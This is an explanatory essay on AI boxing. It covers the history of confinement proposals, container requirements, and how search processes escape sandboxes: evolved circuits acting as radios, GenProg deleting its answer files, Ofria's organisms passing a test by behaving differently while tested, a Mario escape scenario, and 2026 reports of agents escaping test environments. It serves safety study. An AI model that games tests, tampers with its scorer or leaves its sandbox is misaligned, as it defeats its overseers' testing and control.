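# AI boxing: how search processes escape the sandboxes meant to contain them

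## What is an AI box, and what is it meant to do?

AI boxing means running a possibly dangerous artificial intelligence under restrictions on what it can sense, send and change. The box is all the software, hardware, rules and people that impose those restrictions. A sandbox is the software part, an isolated environment for running a program, such as the one a web browser uses for code from unfamiliar sites. The literature also calls boxing "containment" or "confinement", and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three terms as synonyms. According to the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate, any such scheme has to stop the system from acting on the world directly and from persuading somebody to let it out.

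A student taking an exam is in a familiar kind of box. Inside it are the student, a desk, a question paper and a calculator. Outside it are the people who set the paper, the invigilator who walks the aisles and the examiner who marks the answers. A channel is any route by which information or effects pass between inside and outside. The school intends some channels, such as the question paper coming in and the answer booklet going out, but not others, such as a phone in a coat pocket.

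Like the hall, an AI box has three levels. The first is the system inside, here the student. The second is the environment it works in, which is the desk, the paper and the calculator. The third is the rule-setting level, the machinery and people that define the environment, compute the score and decide what happens next. The score is whatever number that machinery produces, which may differ from what the designer wanted. A chemistry mark ought to measure knowledge of chemistry, but a student who gets hold of the mark sheet can have a high mark without knowing any chemistry. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend.

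*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) uses a program that plays the video game Mario to illustrate three layers. The program is the system inside the box, the world of platforms and coins is its environment, and the computer underneath runs the game and keeps score. The designers think of these layers as separate, but physically they may be regions of memory in one machine, and the separation is only as reliable as the software that enforces it.

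Many boxed systems are produced by a search process, which is any procedure that tries many candidates and keeps those that score best. Evolution, neural network training and planning are all search processes, and the candidates may be circuits, programs, sets of network weights or plans. The term "optimiser" is narrower and refers to a system that itself selects actions or outputs for how well they serve some goal. In most early writing on boxes, the boxed system is an optimiser, usually one more intelligent than the people containing it.

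### Three purposes

People have wanted boxes for three different jobs, and a box that does one of them well may be no good for another.

The most modest use of an AI box is testing. A developer has a system whose abilities and aims nobody yet understands, and wants to observe it before giving it access to anything that matters. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues confine themselves to this use and say that containment is not a long-term solution. They see it as a tool for developing systems with more robust safety properties, such as value learning and corrigibility. In value learning, a system learns what people value and acts to further it. Corrigibility is the disposition to help its makers find and fix its faults, or at least not to resist them. A system with both properties would not need a box, but they add that experience with software suggests developers are very unlikely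 to get such a system right on the first attempt.

A more ambitious plan is to keep the system in the box permanently and use its answers, such as a drug design, a proof or a piece of advice. The purest example is an oracle, an AI system built only to answer questions. Because people will act on the answers, the output channel has to stay open for as long as the system is in use. Containment then depends heavily on the gatekeeper, the person who reads the system's output and has the power to let the system out.

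The remaining purpose is to gain time. A box used this way has to hold only long enough for its keepers to notice trouble and respond. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that boxing and similar methods seem mainly to stall a superintelligence, without providing a way to use its full capacity. Meanwhile, a less careful developer may build an unconstrained one that overtakes it. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled system might be nearly as useful as an unconstrained one, or might at least help its keepers reach a more stable situation.

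### From Lampson to Bostrom

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described the problem of confining a program before there were any AI systems worth confining. It starts with a customer who wants to run somebody else's program on private data and be certain that the program cannot send the data back to whoever owns the program. The customer can tell from wrong answers that a program does its job badly, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

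Lampson sorted the ways a confined program can leak information into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places where the confined program can write and an outside program can later read. Legitimate channels exist for a good reason but can carry extra information, as when the bill for the service encodes some of the customer's data. Covert channels were never intended to carry information at all. Lampson's example is the program's effect on the system's load, which another program can observe.

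One rule would block them all: the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson called this total isolation and dismissed it as impractical, because even ordinary requests to the supervisor, the part of the computer that shares out its resources, can carry a signal. He proposed instead that a confined program call only programs that are trusted or also confined, and that the customer determine in advance everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The supervisor enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down. If enforcement takes too many resources, the customer can instead limit how much the covert channels carry and accept that amount of leakage.

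Lampson acknowledged a weakness in this approach: the supervisor's designers have to list all the channels before they can block them, and there is unlikely to be a rigorous way of finding every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For the sake of argument, he treated his own six examples as a sufficient list. That assumption may be reasonable against a dishonest software vendor, but it is less reasonable against a system that can search for channels more thoroughly than the people who drew up the list. Lampson also required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. An AI system that continues to learn while in use does not meet that condition.

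Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, applied the idea to superhuman machines. Rules or physical confinement would hold them while people examined their results and used them safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) replied that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being shut up at home with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters would be about 2,700 years for the prisoner. In that time, Vinge thought, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally lead to freedom. The argument depends only on greater speed, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He expected minds that were also better in kind to be stranger still.

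Vinge's argument against confinement applies to boxed AIs that people use, because the AI escapes through the advice its operators follow. Operators who only observed the system and switched it off after an afternoon would be safer, though still at some risk. Vinge's objection to building rules into the machine's mind is harder to answer. He argues that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous machine, however good the box was.

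David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, described the most complete version of the box. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post, records a talk in which Chalmers went through the ways of making machines steadily more intelligent and said simulated evolution was "where my money is". The evolution would take place in a virtual world that people had built and could monitor. The laws of that world would allow no "red pills", a phrase from the film *The Matrix* that here means actions taken inside the world that lead out of it.

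By 2010 Chalmers had concluded that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless. To be of any use or interest, the system must have some effect on the people outside. At a minimum they have to be able to observe it, and whatever they observe has leaked. Nobody could get an answer from a perfectly sealed box or learn whether the system inside is safe, and sealing it would gain no more time than leaving the machine switched off. Every box worth building therefore has at least one deliberate opening, and the debate is about what can get through.

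Chalmers also warned about information getting into the box. A system that knows enough about people can work out how to get them to let it out, so he advised its keepers not to talk to it or let it read human texts, and even to avoid quirks that would reveal that its virtual world was designed. Today's language models go against that advice before anyone tries to box them, because they learn from enormous quantities of human writing. Chalmers thought that confining a superintelligence was almost certainly hopeless, but he still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, when the systems would be weaker and the method would be safer than giving them bodies.

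*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) tries to make AI boxing a computer science problem. It defines an "AI confinement problem", reviews existing proposals and offers a protocol for a more secure environment. The paper suggests only that this protocol might delay harm from the AI while letting people benefit from it. It ranks types of communication by how much information is shared, and describes a class of questions that are safe to ask.

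Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the distinction most later writers use between capability control, which limits what an AI system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Boxing is one of four capability control methods. John Danaher describes all four, along with Bostrom's reservations, in a chapter summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

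| Method | How it limits the system | Bostrom's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Shuts in the hardware, or narrows the flow of information, at the extreme to typed yes-or-no answers | Physical walls may have weaknesses nobody has thought of; people at the other end are open to manipulation |
| Incentives | Arranges the surroundings so that cooperation pays, for instance by a steady supply of reward tokens | The system may come to distrust the people who hold the rewards, and take precautions against them |
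| Stunting | Slows the hardware, cuts the memory or withholds data | Too much leaves ordinary dumb software, too little leaves a system that can overcome the handicap |
| Tripwires | Shut the project down when behaviour, abilities or internal processing cross a set line | A capable system may get round them, and impatient developers may undermine them |

Bostrom thought these methods were worth combining during development to support motivation selection, but he did not expect them to contain a superintelligence indefinitely. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith (2025) attributes the alignment field's long-standing scepticism about boxing to the same concern, that a superintelligence's strategies would be too varied and sophisticated for anyone to block them all.

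### What a container has to guarantee

By 2016, people had argued a good deal about whether a superintelligence would escape, but had said very little about what a container would consist of. *The AGI Containment Problem* takes up that engineering question. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people at most cognitive tasks. Babcock's slides for a talk on the paper list seven properties that the container must preserve whatever the system inside does.

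The box must run only the code that the researchers want, where they want it. It fails if the system inside gets the machine to execute instructions that the system created. This requirement comes first because code that reaches the level where the rules are set can undo every other guarantee.

An AI box must have no unexpected input or output channels. Data may leak out, as in Lampson's confinement problem, and the system may also learn things about its surroundings that its operators believe it does not know.

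Log files and debugging information must be accurate. Otherwise a system could falsify the record of its own test, and the researchers would approve the system based on that record.

Tripwires, the automatic checks that halt a run, must be reliable, because a tripwire that the system can disable is worse than none: people take its silence as a sign of safety. Babcock separates checks on meaning, such as whether the system is planning to seize power, from technical checks, such as whether its data structures are intact. Checks on meaning depend on how future algorithms work, but engineers could start work on the technical checks at once. The 2017 guidelines add that security boundaries inside the container could keep a system from disabling its tripwires and even from learning what they are.

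Execution must be reproducible, meaning that the same inputs, random seeds and software versions give the same run. Otherwise, a team may see something alarming once and never re-create it or find its cause.

The box must be reset securely between tests. If the system has left something in the hardware that survives a software wipe, the next test starts on a machine that isn't clean.

Finally, tests must be isolated from one another. Otherwise, an earlier test may cause a good result in a later one, and we would learn little about the system from that result.

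This list is more about whether the tests are truthful than about escape in the ordinary sense. An air gap, the physical disconnection of a computer from every network, is therefore not enough. As Babcock and colleagues point out, it does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring or the hardware. Babcock also predicts, in a set of slides, that developers will in practice keep their experiments on networked machines because they need to get work done.

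The software of the time could not meet these requirements by itself either. The team found that every major product for sandboxing or for running one computer inside another had had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years, at a rate that suggested many more would follow. Their remedy was to layer several dissimilar mechanisms, so that a flaw in one would not open the whole container. Layering makes a breach less likely but does not prove that the container is secure, and the team did not think any of the products would ever be strong enough to withstand an intelligence greater than human.

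The researchers grade containers by how much expense and inconvenience developers will accept. Light containment is for developers who do not believe they have a working AGI yet and will use the software as long as it doesn't interfere with their work. Medium containment is for those willing to pay large but reasonable costs to secure their system during tests. Heavy containment is for cases that require a provable guarantee. It limits communication to messages too simple to carry a manipulative argument, perhaps the answers to a few multiple-choice questions.

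The inconvenience of a container can affect its security. The 2017 guidelines warn of a container that is usable only up to a point, after which a researcher breaks something critical to security to get around a limitation. A less restrictive container that people leave on may protect them better than a stricter one they have partly disabled.

### Testing whether it is safe to test

To choose a grade of containment, a team has to know roughly how capable and dangerous its system is, which it learns by running the system. But *The AGI Containment Problem* starts from the premise that testing a system of human-level or greater intelligence may itself be unsafe. The team therefore needs some containment during the test, and if it uses light containment, it has already assumed what the test was meant to find out, which is whether light containment is enough.

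A test result may also mislead. Babcock's slides list things that would help an AGI pursue many different goals: control of the environment it runs in, access to outside resources, more systems like itself, and good scores on tests. If a good score leads to release, a system with almost any aim has a reason to produce one. A pass therefore can't distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one capable enough to recognise what the test was for.

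A team could start with heavy containment and assume nothing about the system. This is logically sound, but few would accept the burden. It also raises a milder form of Chalmers's difficulty, because the team would learn very little about a system that may answer only a few multiple-choice questions, and might wait a long time for a reason to loosen the containment.

Alternatively, the team can test weak systems in light containers, learn how they behave, and strengthen the container before testing each more capable successor. Whether this works depends on how quickly abilities grow. In what the guidelines call a soft takeoff, abilities increase gradually, with much time and effort, and developers can learn about them by experiment. In a hard takeoff, they rise very rapidly past some critical point, possibly because the systems have begun to improve themselves, so a container chosen for the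 last system has to hold a very different one. Experts disagree considerably about which to expect. The guidelines credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with identifying a problem even in the gradual case. As a system comes to surpass the people testing it, it may become able to carry out plans that none of its predecessors could, and that earlier tests therefore could not have revealed.

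## Why does a search process leave its sandbox without any wish to escape?

A search process can escape its sandbox without wanting to if one of its candidates can affect the surrounding machinery. Such a process can be much simpler than the system that people who argue for strong boxes usually picture, which is clever enough to want to get out.

Suppose a designer wants a circuit, a program or a robot gait that does some task well. Let G(x) be how well candidate x really does the task, as the designer would judge it with full knowledge, and let M(x) be the score that the machinery computes. The designer wants the candidate with the highest G. The search returns the candidate with the highest M, because M is the only number it has to go on. Call the difference between them the error, ξ(x):

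M(x) = G(x) + ξ(x)

A candidate can come top through a large G or through a large ξ, and nothing in the search tells the two apart.

Part of the error comes from the formula the designer uses to score candidates. In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking, with some turning somersaults to keep up their speed. The simulator worked as Sims had built it, and the creatures stayed within its rules, but his formula rewarded any fast movement over the ground, including falling.

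The rest of the error comes from the machinery that runs and scores the candidates. A candidate might run on a chip, in a simulator or beside the program that reads its results. If something it does there alters the simulator, the scorer or the surroundings in a way that changes M(x), the search also selects among those alterations. A search over circuits therefore covers everything the circuits do to the room they are in, even if the designer thinks of it as covering only the circuits. A sandbox is supposed to keep such effects out of the score. Where it has a gap, candidates that use the gap score differently from those that don't, and the search ranks them accordingly, even if no candidate contains a model of the sandbox, the score or itself.

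How badly this turns out depends on how large the errors can get. The general problem is called Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once somebody starts to aim for it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calculates how the correlation between M and G among the top scorers changes as selection becomes stricter. If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, the correlation sinks towards zero only slowly. If they follow a power law, in which extreme values are far more common, the correlation can become negative, and stricter selection then returns worse candidates. For such heavy-tailed errors and an overall correlation of ρ, the paper suggests that selecting a smaller fraction of the candidates than √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counterproductive. Even at ρ = 0.99 this threshold is 14%, and a search that keeps the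 best of a million candidates selects a far smaller fraction. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises these results and notes that optimising the score remains useful when G has the heavier tail.

When candidates can affect how they are scored, their scores can be extremely wrong. A better gait may add a few centimetres to the distance a robot walks, but a candidate that alters the recorded distance can raise it to the largest value the record can hold. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems of agents that are part of the world they act on, calls this "extremal" Goodhart. Optimisation moves outside the range in which the score and the goal agreed, and behaviour may change with little or no warning.

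### One candidate in a million

A rare flaw matters because searches are long. Suppose that one candidate in a million reaches the scorer, and that the search tries candidates independently at random. Write p for that one-in-a-million chance. A single try misses with probability 1 − p, and n tries all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of meeting at least one such candidate is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

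If each random candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a gap in the sandbox, the chance that a search hits it at least once is about 1% after ten thousand tries, 63% after a million, and over 99.99% after ten million. A designer who tested the sandbox with a thousand random candidates would have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong, and might then start a search of ten million that was almost certain to hit the gap.

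The n in the formula counts every candidate the search runs, including those it discards, because the search has to run a candidate to score it. If a candidate deletes a file or sends a message, it has already done so by the time the search scores it, and discarding the candidate doesn't undo the action.

Most searches build new tries from earlier ones. *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes the usual cycle, in which a program copies, mutates and combines the best candidates and then scores the results, which should raise the population's scores over time. AlphaEvolve, a recent system for evolving computer programs, follows the same cycle but has a language model make the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares the method to hill-climbing and reports that it excels where the score is smooth enough to climb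 and sometimes struggles elsewhere.

Climbing can reach the scorer in far fewer tries. Suppose the one-in-a-million candidate needs three features, and a random change supplies any given one of them one time in a hundred. Independent tries have to hit all three at once, which takes a million tries on average. But if each feature raises the score a little by itself, the search keeps the first while it looks for the second, so it needs about a hundred tries for each feature, or three hundred in total.

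Climbing doesn't help if the features add nothing to the score until all three are in place. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, describe this problem in GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software and scores them by how many tests they pass. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so a perfect repair scored one point more than no repair, with no scores in between to climb. In that situation, they write, genetic search easily becomes random search. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent sampling from a language model can often match evolutionary search at a fraction of the cost. Climbing might even lead the search away from a gap, if an early legitimate success makes it spend its remaining tries on variations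 of that success. The figures for independent tries are therefore a baseline, and a real search may do much better or much worse.

The effect of selection is easier to predict once a candidate has reached the scorer. Under independent sampling, such candidates stay at one in a million. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that in an evolving population, a single candidate with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, and its method then spreads until further search is meaningless. It proposes that a separate AI agent read the code of every candidate that passes evaluation and bar suspected hacks from becoming parents.

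### The evolved radio

The best physical demonstrations come from researchers who used evolution to wire real electronics. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex was the first to do this with a chip that software can rewire. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), the circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 logic cells in a corner of the chip. Many people thought this couldn't be done. The circuit had no clock or outside components to time the tones against, and each cell responded in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times too fast to be obviously useful.

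A desktop computer loaded each candidate onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored it on the difference between its average output for one tone and for the other. In earlier experiments, Thompson had recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, and those failed because small improvements did not raise the score. He also had to calibrate the scoring formula so that a circuit that just connected its input to its output would score zero, because the search otherwise got stuck on those useless circuits.

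The experiment evolved a population of 50 circuits over 5,000 generations, making about 250,000 evaluations in two to three weeks. If each evaluation had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a gap, a search of that length would have a 22% chance of hitting one by luck alone. The final circuit told the tones apart perfectly. Thompson found that only 32 of its 100 cells mattered, and that some of those had no connection through which they could influence the output. Yet when he held those unconnected cells at a constant value, the circuit got worse, in one case severely. Thompson thought they might be acting through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

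The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked over the ten-degree temperature range in which the population had evolved, but became unsteady when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. Its score dropped by about 7% on a different area of the same chip. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and another hundred generations of evolution restored full performance.

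Thompson's circuit did the job it was scored on, so it is not a case of reward hacking. It matters for boxing because the chip's designers had described the chip as a set of gates passing ones and zeros along wires, but that description did not limit the search. The candidates ran on physical silicon, so anything the silicon did could affect their scores.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar experiment, six years later, that went wrong in a more instructive way. The goal was to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency, in this case 25 kHz. Engineers normally set the timing of such a circuit with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted to do without one. Programmable switches on a board could connect ten transistors in any arrangement, and a computer built and measured every candidate in real hardware.

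Layzell at first gave points only for oscillation, but transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so the search had nowhere to start. The final formula therefore also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if the signal was only noise. A circuit whose frequency was above 60 Hz earned a bonus, which grew as the average frequency approached 25 kHz and as the lowest and highest of twenty readings came closer together. The 60 Hz floor kept hum from the 50 Hz British mains supply from passing as oscillation. Since the readings were 100 microseconds apart, a circuit had to perform for only two milliseconds.

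Ten of 20 runs succeeded, producing oscillators within 1% of the target frequency with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell call these the first oscillators evolved in hardware to reach their target. The team found it hard to establish how the circuits worked. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulated version that included all the stray capacitance the team expected did not oscillate.

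Some circuits scored well without being oscillators. On an oscilloscope they gave a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits seemed to be amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The waves were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn the circuits a good score. The search had in effect built a radio receiver, with the copper tracks on the circuit board as its aerial.

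This happened despite careful design. Layzell had foreseen that an outside signal might pass for oscillation and had blocked the obvious one, the mains. The search needed the points for noise so that it could improve gradually, but gradual improvement could lead to amplifiers as well as oscillators. The short measurement kept the experiment fast. Each choice helped the search work, but together they allowed a circuit to succeed by picking up an outside signal, as a radio does, instead of generating its own oscillation.

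The radio is the kind of unintended inward channel that Babcock's list of container requirements forbids. Layzell's bench had others. Earlier circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as part of their own wiring, and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Some oscillators ran until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell expect evolution in unrestricted hardware to exploit "any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour", anywhere in the surroundings.

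They add that no simulation could have produced the radio, because a simulation's programmer must decide in advance how a candidate and its surroundings can interact. By that argument, a fully simulated world should be harder to escape than a laboratory bench, but programmers also allow some interactions by mistake.

### Gaps in software

Lehman and colleagues collected many such mistakes, and most of those relevant to boxing involve simulated physics. After the falling towers, Sims tried to evolve swimmers. The simulator calculated motion in small steps, which worked well for ordinary movement but accumulated errors when something moved very fast. Creatures that twitched small parts of their bodies gained free energy from those errors and shot through the water. Sims expected this. Langdon's *Genetic Programming entries for Karl Sims* quotes the 1994 paper's warning that simulation bugs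 "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures".

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that brings an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied forces too large for the program to store, so the value overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero, which counted as a very gentle landing.

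Robotics researchers have measured how much a gap of this kind can inflate a score. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports a controller for a four-legged robot that evolved only in simulation. It carried the virtual robot 1.29 metres in ten seconds but the real robot only 0.41 metres, so more than two-thirds of the simulated score was error. When the researchers tested a few candidates on the real robot during the search, and favoured behaviours that were similar in both settings, they got a controller that walked 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 in reality. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) maps the scores of a two-parameter family of gaits on a similar robot, once in simulation and once on the physical machine. The two maps differ greatly, and in one corner the simulated scores are high and the real ones very bad. Unstable gaits are especially hard to simulate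 accurately. Still, many gaits did well on both maps, so the search could have found one that worked in reality, but it needed some real-world testing to select for it.

Other candidates damaged the scorer. In one GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, perfect scores suddenly appeared, although the programs were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files. With nothing left to compare against, the test gave every candidate a perfect score, whereas an error in the physics helps only the candidates that use it.

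Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, listed further surprises among the sandboxing lessons in his keynote slides, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013). Some candidates shut down the process that had started them. Others used so much memory that the operating system began killing programs, occasionally including GenProg itself, to free memory. Others sent the software's developers so many emails that Amazon, whose computers the team was renting, warned the team that they looked like spammers.

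The emails are the clearest case in this literature of a search process leaving its sandbox, since they reached people outside over the internet. They also had the least connection to the score, because a candidate doesn't rank higher for emailing a developer or for killing the search that is evaluating it. Both were side effects of running large numbers of altered programs on a machine with a working network connection, and they happened whether or not the search went on to favour the programs responsible. A search can therefore leave its sandbox because selection favours candidates that exploit a gap, or because it runs so many candidates that a few get through by chance, even when this doesn't raise their score.

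The case most relevant to safety testing involves no damage. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small self-copying programs, adapt to a high mutation rate, and wanted to keep them from adapting simply by replicating faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates should then have stayed level, and they did for a while before they began to rise.

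The test environment always supplied the same inputs. The surviving organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. Ofria changed the test to draw inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could replicate quickly afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test, tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment, and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

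No organism knew that it was under test. Ofria's procedure removed every mutant that looked fast in the test environment, so the only fast mutants left were those that looked slow there. Any test that decides what survives filters candidates in this way. If a candidate can pass the test without having the property being tested for, repeated testing breeds candidates that do so.

### How much the anecdotes can show

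These examples all come from a collection of good stories. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists in their field, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Some of the 32 don't involve gaps, and instead describe evolution finding better solutions than anyone expected or repeating something found in biology. The collection can show that failures of this kind occur in many unrelated systems, but not how often, because people rarely write in about a search that did what they wanted.

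There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers who find an exploit usually fix it and publish the final, successful experiment. Lehman and colleagues give this as a reason why practitioners know the phenomenon well but the literature rarely mentions it. They believe that a mismatch between the score and the intention is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people, and they suggest a survey to measure surprise properly.

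GenProg's developers reported that the system had repaired 55 of 105 software defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct repairs for only 2. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported repairs produced the right output even on the inputs used to test them, in part because some of the tests checked only that the program had finished without reporting an error. Of the 110 repairs that did pass a proper check on those inputs, 104 amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality. When the team corrected the tests, added cases that exposed the bad repairs and ran GenProg again on those defects, it produced no repairs.

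GenProg's developers, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), have since replied in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*. They accept that tests are only a partial specification, and that a program can always satisfy them without satisfying the full one. But they think that comparing each repair with the one a human developer wrote is too strict. One GenProg repair removed a faulty loop, which limited a program to 127 types of request but made no practical difference because only 30 types existed. They also argue that deleting a feature may be the right repair for a dangerous security hole when no human is available. This is a fair point about what counts as a good repair, but it hardly addresses the repairs that failed their own test inputs.

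The count shows that the great majority of a system's reported successes can score well without doing what its designers intended. It doesn't show how often candidates interfere with the scorer, as the file-deleting program did, and no one seems to have measured that. Searches also often produce what was intended. Half of Layzell's runs produced real oscillators, and Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions to most of 67 mathematical problems.

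People patched most of these flaws, and the patches often worked. Once Sims had corrected the simulator, the creatures evolved legitimate ways of moving, and the GenProg team eventually got proper repairs in the cases Lehman and colleagues describe. After other patches, the search found another flaw. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, scored them on the height of their centre of gravity, and got some tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and got long poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. William Punch, working with physicists on low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, got a solution that put every atom at the same point. The physicists amended their model, the next solution broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

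Researchers still normally patch an evaluator after a search has exploited a flaw in it. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep. Two of the evolved programs had inflated scores because the evaluator did not enforce a condition on their output. The researchers added the missing check and reran the first program, and they replaced the second with an earlier program from the same search.

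In each of these cases, somebody noticed the flaw after the candidate had run, usually because a score was too good or a video looked absurd. Finding a flaw this late is acceptable when a failure wastes an afternoon. Whether it is acceptable for a box depends on what a candidate can do in its first run and whether its behaviour looks absurd to the people watching. Ofria needed three attempts to find a method that worked, even against programs that understood nothing.

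### Mario, level by level

A search process can find and exploit a bug in a game without planning. Lehman and colleagues report that a team at the University of Freiburg applied a simple evolutionary method to the Atari game Q\*bert. The method found a sequence of moves after which the game gave out points continuously instead of advancing to the next level. This raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The original game's developers hadn't known about the bug, even after decades of play.

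The Mario example in *The AGI Containment Problem* involves a system that plans. The paper supposes an AI as capable as one of the smartest humans, whose only objective is a high score.

The AI starts inside the game, where it learns to run and jump and then explores whatever else the game allows. It finds some things we would call bugs, but it treats them like any other part of the game and uses the ones that raise its score.

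Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code on the console. An AI that did the same would have reached the machine underneath the game, where the score is a number in memory. It could set that number to the largest value that fits, 2³¹ − 1 (a little over two billion), which it could not earn by playing, however skillfully.

A system that has reached the highest score a game can store might stop there. But the software that connects a game to an AI sometimes converts the score to a larger number format, so a system that gets into that software can reach a still higher score. If it found a flaw there too, it would have left two enclosures, raised its score by many orders of magnitude each time, and ended up running on an ordinary server.

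On the server, the AI might learn that there are people, an internet and other games of Mario with low scores, depending on how the server's owners had set it up. According to the paper, what happens next could be harmless or quite problematic.

From the first level to the last, the AI looks for whatever raises its score, and it never aims to leave the game. Only someone who knows which part was supposed to be the game can see the boundary between the game and the console. The radio circuits crossed a boundary in the same sense.

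The story relies on some generous assumptions. Training a system on a score does not guarantee that the score becomes its objective, since a search can also produce an inner optimiser with a goal of its own. The final step needs an objective that covers all games of Mario, because an AI whose objective covered only the number in its own record would have no reason to interfere with anyone else's game. The earlier steps are more believable because they need only an objective tied to the number the machinery reports. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of eleven mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, reward hacking is "a constant problem" with AI assistants.

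Planning removes the main obstacle to a blind search. If a route to the scorer needs three features that earn nothing separately, evolution can't build them up one at a time and must wait for all three to appear together by chance. A planner that knows how software usually fails can work out that the three belong together and combine them on its first try. The one-in-a-million figure was the proportion of random candidates that reach the scorer, so it doesn't apply to a planner. A planner can also reject most candidates without running them. Ofria and Layzell had thousands of runs in which to notice something odd, but people running a planner might see very few failed attempts before one succeeds.

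Some people object to calling this escape because the word suggests a prisoner, and the circuits and organisms had no idea of an outside to get to. Even Lehman and colleagues write of evolution's "creative mischief" and of organisms "playing dead", though they know that no intent was involved. The lack of a motive should not reassure us, because the radio worked just as well without one, and a sandbox that is safe only from things that want to leave would not have stopped it.

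Intent does affect what happens after an escape. Thompson's circuit faltered on a cold evening, and the evolved radio would presumably have gone quiet if someone had switched off the computers nearby. Neither could adapt. Ofria's organisms got around a repair, but only because mutation and selection were still running on Ofria's machine, and stopping the experiment would have stopped them. An optimiser that leaves its sandbox can keep choosing actions outside it, and shutting down the search that produced it may no longer stop it.

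## What has happened when AI agents were tested in sandboxes?

In 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and, in some cases, broken into other organisations' computers. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Unlike an evolved circuit, it can plan.

Most of the cases come from cybersecurity evaluations, which developers run before release to learn how much damage a model could do. In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, testers hide a piece of data (the flag) on another machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The sandbox therefore has to contain a system that the testers have told to break into computers, often with its safeguards switched off so that they can see its full ability.

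The disclosures began in April with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Booth (2026) writes in the Time article *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Anthropic learned of the escape when the model emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that the testers had told Mythos to try to escape. The case is therefore evidence that the model could escape, but it is little evidence of whether the model would try unasked.

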